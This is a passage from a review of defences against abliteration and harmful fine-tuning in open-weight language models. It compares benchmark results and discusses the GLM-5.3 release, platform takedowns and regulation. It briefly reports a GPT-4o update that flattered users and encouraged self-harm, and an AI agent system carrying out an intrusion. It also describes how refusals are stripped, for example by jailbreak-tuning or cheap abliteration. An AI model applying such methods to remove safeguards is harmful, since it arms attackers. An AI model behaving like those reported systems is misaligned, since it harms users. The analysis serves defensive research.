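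The search through 100 configurations partly addresses such complaints. It gave INSEP, ART, AMRA, ReFAT and Representation Rerouting the same number of attempts on Qwen2.5-7B. The best configurations of the other four defences scored between 0.398 and 0.763, below INSEP's average of 0.864 on that model with default settings. Poorly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to explain INSEP's lead there. The ranking of the other four is much less certain, because three of them gained at least 0.12 from the search, which is more than most of the gaps between adjacent defences in the main table.

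The first-place defence was also compared only with the others in the test, which did not include DeepRefusal, extended refusal, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) or Fool's Gold. DDO appeared in September 2026, after the team had run its evaluation. Fool's Gold would need a different measure because it doesn't try to preserve refusal after the attack.

### Why did ReFAT do worse than no defence?

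ReFAT trains a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed. In their own tests on Mistral 7B, Yu and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks that remove this direction from 85.6 to 21.1 per cent. In the joint test, ReFAT lowered the same model's harm score under basic abliteration only from 0.720 to 0.588. A harm score and a success rate are different measures, but not different enough to explain the gap between these results.

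Stronger attacks are part of the explanation. Brugere and colleagues chose the most effective layer for each defended model. They also ran Heretic, which averaged 0.704 against ReFAT across the eight models. Muhamed and colleagues had also found ReFAT strong against their standard attack but weak against Heretic.

But the strength of the attack can't explain why two models did worse under basic abliteration with ReFAT than without a defence. Harm rose from 0.097 to 0.819 on Phi-4 and from 0.121 to 0.570 on Gemma-2-2B. Both models had resisted the basic edit fairly well before ReFAT training removed most of that resistance.

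The training data are a likely reason that ReFAT did worse when rebuilt than in the original study. No public code exists for ReFAT, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. They kept the published learning rate and the published frequencies for removing and re-estimating the refusal direction, but chose their own training examples from two public collections. In the original study, the examples alone had provided more than half of Gemma 7B's protection. In the rebuilt version, the whole method often reduced protection. It also made five of the eight models refuse fewer harmless requests than before, as one would expect if the new examples had made the models more compliant in general.

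The search for better settings doesn't rule this out, because it didn't vary the training examples. It varied how often and how strongly the direction was removed, the number of layers it was removed from, and the size of the adapter. The best of ReFAT's 100 versions scored 0.398 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.503 for the undefended model in the same comparison.

The joint test is therefore good evidence that a developer who follows the ReFAT paper may end up with a weaker model, but it tells us little about the models ReFAT's inventors trained. They have released their defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and running the joint test's attacks on it would show whether the problem is the method or the joint test's reproduction of it.

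### Defences designed against retraining

Before abliteration became common, researchers worried mainly about harmful fine-tuning, and they designed TAR, RepNoise and SEAM to resist it.

TAR rehearses the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training. They copy it, fine-tune the copy on harmful data, measure how harmful the copy has become, and adjust the original weights so that the next copy will turn out safer. Over many rounds this minimises

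λ₁ × (average harm loss of the attacked copies) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary text).

The second term also keeps the model's activations on ordinary text close to what they were. To save computation, TAR uses the same shortcut as ART: it finds the change that would improve the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights.

How well TAR worked in simulation depended on the choice of harm loss. With one version, the simulated attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back, so the attack was only delayed. Tamirisa and colleagues switched to a different loss for their work on hazardous knowledge, and it held the attacker back throughout their simulations. Qi and colleagues later got past TAR with an attack that steadied the first few steps, which suggests that some of the original problem remained.

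TAR protected refusal only modestly, even in its inventors' own tests. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful requests succeeded on average 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, 72.5 per cent with no defence and 84.8 per cent with Representation Rerouting. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

RepNoise, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, allowed 74.5 per cent in the same comparison, though on an older model, Llama-2-7B.

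SEAM sets a trap. It arranges the weights so that any step towards harmful answers is also a step away from general competence. Fine-tuning follows the gradient, which records how the loss changes as each weight changes. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity between two gradients,

similarity = (g_harm · g_ok) ÷ (‖g_harm‖ ‖g_ok‖),

where g_harm comes from harmful answers and g_ok from ordinary ones. An attacker's step of size η changes the weights by −η g_harm, which changes the loss on ordinary answers by about −η (g_harm · g_ok). Suppose g_harm is (2, 0), g_ok is (−1, 1) and η is 0.1. The change is −0.1 × (−2) = +0.2, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones.

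### Do they stop abliteration?

SEAM's trap works only against attacks that follow a gradient, whereas abliteration subtracts a direction that the attacker has measured. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks but not against abliteration. Neither defence removes the harmful knowledge itself, so a method that only disables refusal can still expose it.

Kuo and colleagues confirmed this on Llama 3.1 8B by testing TAR, SEAM, RepNoise and Vaccine, a defence that trains a model to tolerate small disturbances of its activations. Abliteration succeeded on 79 to 98 per cent of requests with these defences, compared with 99 per cent for the undefended model.

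As in the tests of ART, those rates combine the successes of dozens of edits, so the team also measured single edits, which it chose in advance using separate requests. Against SEAM, a single edit succeeded on 58 per cent of requests, compared with 73 per cent for all 96 edits combined in the same experiment. SEAM would therefore offer little protection against an uploaded copy of the model with just one edit.

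TAR did much better in that experiment, with 6 per cent for the single edit and 26 per cent for the full set. But in the later comparison that produced the 79 to 98 per cent range, which used the same base model and the same requests, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83 per cent of the time. The two experiments used separate set-ups, so TAR's resistance may depend heavily on how the developer trains it. The more resistant version also scored much lower on MMLU, at 47.4 per cent, against 68.0 for the undefended model and 63.0 for SEAM.

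### Do abliteration defences stop retraining?

Brugere and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data with each defence in place. The table compares the resulting harm scores with those from the most effective abliteration attack. The last column shows the higher of the two scores, which is what an attacker free to choose either method would get.

| Llama-3.2-1B | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after worst abliteration attack | Higher of the two |
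|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 0.705 | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 | 0.790 |

After fine-tuning, all seven defended models scored between 0.705 and 0.790, within 0.07 of the undefended model. Four scored slightly worse than the undefended model, including Booster, which was designed to resist fine-tuning. The LAT model's abliteration score was very low because it refused every request, including harmless ones.

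Brugere and colleagues give the failure of every defence as a reason for leaving harmful fine-tuning out of their main test. But for a developer deciding whether to publish a model, a test that every defence fails is at least as important as one that ranks them. This evidence comes from one small model, but a much larger set of fine-tuning tests supports the same conclusion.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues used their TamperBench benchmark to test 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, none of which was abliteration. Six train the model on harmful examples, two train it on harmless text, and one leaves the weights unchanged and alters the numbers that encode the prompt. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are for the most harmful version of each attack that kept the model's loss of ability within the benchmark's limit.

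Every model failed, with the most effective attack on each one reaching a harm score above 0.74. These scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples with a jailbreak phrase built in. One version produced the highest harm score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when the attacker trained all the weights and 0.81 with a small adapter. The other three harmful methods averaged 0.76 to 0.79. An attacker therefore gains little from the more elaborate methods or from training the whole model. Even fine-tuning on harmless text raised harm scores, so users can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

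The ranking of models is harder to interpret, since small models scored lower mostly because their answers were worse. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under the harmful attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12 and 10 per cent). In the Qwen3 family, post-trained versions resisted slightly better than versions with pre-training alone. The order was reversed in the Llama 3 family, because the post-trained versions wrote more detailed and convincing harmful answers once they complied.

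Larger models did not appear safer in a preliminary test with adapter-based harmful fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller counterpart.

Hossain and colleagues also attacked the five released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that have a defence: ReFAT, Representation Rerouting, LAT, TAR and CRL. CRL extends Representation Rerouting by grouping together the activations from harmful requests, so that the model can't answer them in detail. After the harmful attacks, four of the five refused about as rarely as the undefended model, around 10 per cent of the time. TAR refused 38 per cent of the time, and its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's.

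TAR partly succeeded, but it made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while the undefended model scored about 45 per cent. The TAR model lost some marks for answers in the wrong format, but its score rose only to 24 per cent when a language model marked the answers regardless of format.

The team also trained seven defences itself on each of three base models, with similar results. Booster, CRL and two others left average harm under the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, and average harm was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harm on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

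Some of these defences do work against the weaker attacks they were designed for. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short run in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, harm was at least 0.82 with every version they tried. Booster could therefore be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where it can limit the training and inspect the data, but those limits don't apply to someone who has downloaded the weights.

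### When the attacker can choose

On Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP reduces the harm done by the best abliteration attack from 0.832 to 0.146. But the attacker can switch to fine-tuning, so the harm done by the attacker's best available option falls only from 0.832 to 0.717. By this second measure, INSEP is no better than AMRA, even though INSEP came first in the joint test and AMRA came last.

Kuo and colleagues' results on a larger model allow the same comparison for the defences designed against retraining. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

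| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

A defence against either fine-tuning or abliteration mostly redirects the attacker to the other. TAR lowers the success of fine-tuning by 26 points, but an attacker who switches to abliteration loses only 16 points. ART lowers the success of abliteration by 34 points, but an attacker who switches to fine-tuning loses only 22 points.

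Fine-tuning takes more effort than abliteration, so defences that push attackers towards fine-tuning have some value. A model that withstands the public abliteration tools would stop people who know no other method, but not someone willing to train a small adapter. In TamperBench, training a small adapter worked almost as well as retraining the whole model.

Developers can't rely on ordinary progress in safety training to make models resistant to abliteration. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight releases and found that the newer ones were not always harder to strip of refusals.

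TAR and ART work better together than either does alone. Combined, they reduce the attacker's best result from 99 to 67 per cent, the lowest in the table. The attacker still gets answers to about two requests in three, and the developer may also have to accept TAR's damage to the model's general abilities.

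## Why can a defence not reach models already published?

Researchers may well find stronger defences than those tested so far, but even a perfect one would protect only the models that developers release with it. This limit comes from how developers distribute open-weight models, not from a weakness in any one method.

1. A checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. Anyone who has it can run it on their own machine, with no internet connection and no account.
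2. The developer has no channel to that copy. As Russinovich notes, released weights send back no telemetry, meaning automatic reports on their use. The developer can't see who holds a copy or send them a correction.
3. A hardened version is a second file. Publishing it does not alter or delete the first.
4. A defence therefore protects a model only if the developer builds it in before the first release.

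A developer could publish software that checks for updates before it runs the model, but users could load the same weights into a different program. The developer can also take down the official download. Casper and colleagues say that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, also says that releasing an open-weight model cannot be undone.

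### How hosted models differ

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

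A host can also respond to a new jailbreak prompt by strengthening a filter or closing an account.

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. GLM-5.3-Flash is a cheaper, faster relative of GLM-5.3, the leading model of the Chinese company Z.ai. In the blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash refused to explain how to build a pipe bomb when asked on Z.ai's own service. Within about a week of Z.ai publishing the weights, abliterated copies were available to download.

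A published defence also stays the same after release, while attacks keep improving. For example, in tests by Muhamed and colleagues, ReFAT nearly stopped the standard attack but did almost nothing against the automated tool Heretic. A host that learned of such a gap could retrain and replace its model. ReFAT's inventors could publish a better version, but people who had downloaded the old one would still have it.

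### Public twins

A public twin is an undefended version of the same model that is already available. If one exists, an attacker can abliterate it and has no reason to attack the defended version.

Fool's Gold does not work if a twin is public, and Decoy Direction Optimization assumes that the attacker lacks one. Russinovich tested Fool's Gold on eight models that were already public, using them as stand-ins for models that a developer had not yet released. His results therefore show what the method might do for a future model, but not how to protect those eight.

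The other defences have the same problem, whether or not their inventors mention it. An attacker chooses among all the models that anyone has published, so what matters is

attacker's best option = the largest value, over all public models, of the skill that remains once the refusals are gone.

Suppose three public models score 60, 70 and 80 on some measure of dangerous skill, and only the 80-point model has a defence, which never fails. The attacker abliterates the 70-point model instead, so the defence reduces the dangerous skill available to the attacker by 10 points. If the developer of the 70-point model then publishes a hardened version, the attacker loses nothing more, because the original is still available.

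A hardened successor is more useful if it also has abilities that the old version lacks, because attackers will then want the new one. The old version may still help them, because they can use it to measure the refusal direction without interference from the defence. This method worked against Representation Rerouting but not against DeepRefusal. A developer who hardens a successor should therefore test it with directions from every earlier public version.

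Before the release, the developer also has to keep undefended copies of the model from leaking. A copy that leaked from a testing partner would undo the defence as surely as one the developer published.

### Base models

Many developers also publish a base model, the version from before post-training. It continues text instead of answering requests, and it has had no refusal training, so abliteration has nothing to remove. It contains the same knowledge from pre-training as the chat model.

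An attacker who starts from the base model has to teach it to follow instructions, which takes more effort than abliteration. The effort is modest for small models, since in TamperBench harmful fine-tuning worked about as well on base models as on post-trained ones.

How useful a base model is to an attacker depends on when in training the dangerous skill appeared. Facts about chemistry or biology come mostly from pre-training, so the base model has them. An attacker could even use it to check answers from a model with Fool's Gold, which works only if the attacker has no other source of correct answers. Hacking skill can come later. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai added training that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and its ability to exploit them also grew, more than its designers had intended. A base model from before that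 stage would lack most of the gain.

A developer who relies on a defence in the chat model therefore has to consider withholding the base model, which would hinder the researchers who study and build on it. Filtering the pre-training data avoids this conflict for new models, because the base model and the chat model both lack what the filter removed.

### Do old models matter?

One counterargument is that undefended models matter less as better ones appear. People do move to newer models quickly. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025 at least five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were less than a year old. If developers began to harden every new release, the undefended models already in circulation would fall further behind the best models each year.

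This is true of relative ability, but much harm depends on absolute ability. A model that can guide a novice through a hazardous procedure today will still be able to in five years. Hacking is a more hopeful case because defenders can fix the flaws that an old model can exploit, though many systems go unpatched for a long time.

The reply also assumes that nearly all developers will defend their models. If one company hardens its best model and another publishes an equally capable one without a defence, attackers use the undefended model. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

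A hardened default version would cover most users, since most people take the default, but most users aren't trying to remove refusals. Those who want an abliterated copy can search for one by name among thousands. A hardened default mainly helps people who build products on a model and want it to refuse, although they can still weaken its refusals by accident if they fine-tune it.

The best reply is that even a temporary delay is useful. In the earlier example, if a rival publishes an undefended 80-point model four months after the defended one, the defence has still delayed access to an undefended model of that ability by four months. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has measured how long such delays might last for hacking skill. It found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.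 For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Defenders can do a lot in that time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that could write sophisticated attacks without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

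But that delay came from withholding the weights. A defence inside published weights would have to hold for months to match it. Russinovich writes that abliterated versions appear within days of essentially every popular release. Tool makers might need weeks to notice and adapt to an unfamiliar defence, but once one person succeeds, everyone else can download the result.

### The case of GLM-5.3

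GLM-5.3 is a practical test of these replies. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the security risk, then published them later that month.

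Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their analysis on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the main results. On ExploitBench, where a model must build a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

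In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The published model had little to stop such use. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about 1,200 dollars, which is far more than abliteration costs on smaller models but still trivial for a criminal group.

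By early September, a start-up called Abliteration was offering a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The company described it as a tool for offensive hacking and for testing other systems, and said the model would still not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated the model highly. Its September assessment, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0,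 according to a news agency report by Baptista and Chen. Anthropic measured a much lower 12 per cent for GLM-5.3, presumably because it counted only complete attacks.

Evidence of actual harm is thin. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the long run, because victims often discover attacks late and can rarely tell which model an attacker used. The weights will remain available however the evidence turns out.

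GLM-5.3 supports the claim that old models lose importance, since an attacker who wants hacking help would now prefer it to GLM-5.2. But a defence against abliteration, even a perfect one, can now keep hacking help from attackers only if the model it protects is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, which they can already use.

### What anyone can still do after release

Platforms can refuse to distribute edited copies. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive hacking. The uploader's other edited models stayed up, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could get by accepting some conditions, and so did other uploaders' models with similar marketing. Hugging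 Face did not explain why it had removed only that one.

Part of the difficulty is that the policy depends on what a model is for. Abliteration removes refusals in general, so an abliterated model isn't necessarily designed for attacks, and an uploader can avoid the clearest violation by changing the model's description. Andrew Arditi, whose research established the method, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

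Removing an edited model from a platform affects only people who use that platform. Users keep the copies they have already saved, and the uploader can post the file elsewhere. Removal still helps somewhat, because most users download an edited model instead of making one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the resulting models on a mass scale without restriction is a different matter.

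Licences bind people who are willing to obey them or whom the developer can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which noze's *GLM-5.3* describes as more permissive than usual for a licence with restrictions. GLM-5.3-Flash has the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose. A licence may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, who is already prepared to break more serious rules.

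Whoever deploys a model can filter its inputs and outputs, which protects the deployer's own customers even if the model has lost its refusals. The deployer is responsible for running these filters. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves have to manage access, logging, monitoring and the enforcement of their own policies. An attacker who runs the model alone will leave the filters out.

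Someone can also restore refusals to a model that has lost them. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave this task to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol. The agent started from an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 4 12B and had 12 hours and a server with one graphics processor. It wrote example conversations, trained a new adapter on them, tested the result on 338 development questions, and used the results to design the next attempt. The final version it chose was trained on 1,098 distinct conversations.

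Skye and Eam then tested that version on 337 questions the agent had not used for development. A model graded each question three times, so the table counts judgements.

| Gemma 4 12B | Official release | Abliterated | Refusals restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgements of needless refusal | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

The restored model gave less harmful help than Google's own release, but it declined about 7 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2 per cent for the official version. That exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set. The test was also fairly narrow, because the development and final questions came from the same two public collections and the team had left out biology and medicine.

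The result shows that abliteration doesn't permanently damage a model's ability to refuse, and that a company that has an edited model could repair it with few resources. The repair doesn't help against an attacker, who has no reason to install the repaired version. Skye and Eam also didn't test whether the restored refusals would survive a second abliteration. They used ordinary fine-tuning, which gave little protection against abliteration in tests by Xie and colleagues.

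### What developers do and what the law requires

It is not clear that any major developer has built a defence against abliteration into a published model. The precautions that developers have described for recent releases are of other kinds, including OpenAI's trial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot's cuts to the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights. If the uploader whom Stokel-Walker quotes is right that the abliterated version of GLM-5.3 declines only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, any protection in the published model did not stop the edit.

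Much of the work on defences comes from universities, although Russinovich works at Microsoft. Developers have several reasons to hesitate before adopting a defence. Most defences reduce conversation quality or cause needless refusals, nearly all the published tests involve models far smaller than the leading open ones, and a company that announced a defence would invite people to break it. Protecting a new model also has limited benefit while rivals publish unprotected ones.

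The law does little to change these incentives. According to SUN MEDIA, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in August 2026 under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release. The framework does not cover open-source models, and no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

Özcan and colleagues describe the rules in the European Union and China as of July 2025, and these may have changed since. That month the EU issued the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code advises developers of all general-purpose models, open or closed, to adopt core technical safety measures before release. For open-weight models, which developers can hardly monitor after release, it emphasises pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings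 to people who build on the model. Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, had reportedly committed to the Code.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. jyn attributes the refusals of Z.ai's hosted GLM-5.3-Flash to legal requirements. Z.ai can enforce such requirements on its own servers, but a person who downloads the weights in another country decides what the model will refuse.

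None of the rules in these accounts requires a model to keep refusing after someone edits its weights. A law could impose that duty on future releases. The law would need to name the attacks a model must withstand, and no current defence would meet the requirement if those attacks included fine-tuning. It would bind only developers within its jurisdiction, and it could not change the copies people already hold.

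### Openness and restraint

Developers cannot add a defence to a model they have already published because they no longer control the copies people have downloaded, and many users value that independence. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. With a hosted model, the host can do all three.

Casper and colleagues list wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits of open weights. Their example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best available. Research on abliteration depends on the same access, since outsiders can't examine a model's refusal direction without its weights.

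Openness can also help defenders in an emergency. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how Hugging Face handled an intrusion, disclosed in July 2026, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company first tried to analyse the attack by submitting large volumes of real attack data to leading models on commercial services, but this did not work. Boudier advises security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. The incident also points to a risk of defences against abliteration, because if refusals really were impossible to remove, a security team whose model mistook its work for an attack would have no remedy.

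One reason for restraint is that a developer can't take back a model after publishing it, but can still publish one that was held back. When the danger is uncertain, holding the model back leaves time to learn more. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They argue against waiting for such evidence before acting, because by the time it arrives, it will be too late to recall the model responsible.

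A developer achieves less by withholding a model when others are close behind. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months holds, withholding the model delays the spread of its hacking capabilities by roughly that long. The delay helps if defenders use it, as the organisations with access to Mythos Preview did, but it helps less against dangers that nobody can patch.

These arguments are stronger for some models than for others. Withholding the weights of a small model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download protects no one and deprives its users of a good deal. If a model would give attackers something substantially better than their best existing option, the tests in earlier sections give no grounds for trusting a built-in defence to contain it. Özcan and colleagues accordingly propose tiers of access based on what a model can do and how well its developer has shown it to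 be safe. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers partial access first and watches for unexpected uses. If testers get past the defence at that stage, the developer can still repair it before anyone has a copy of the model.
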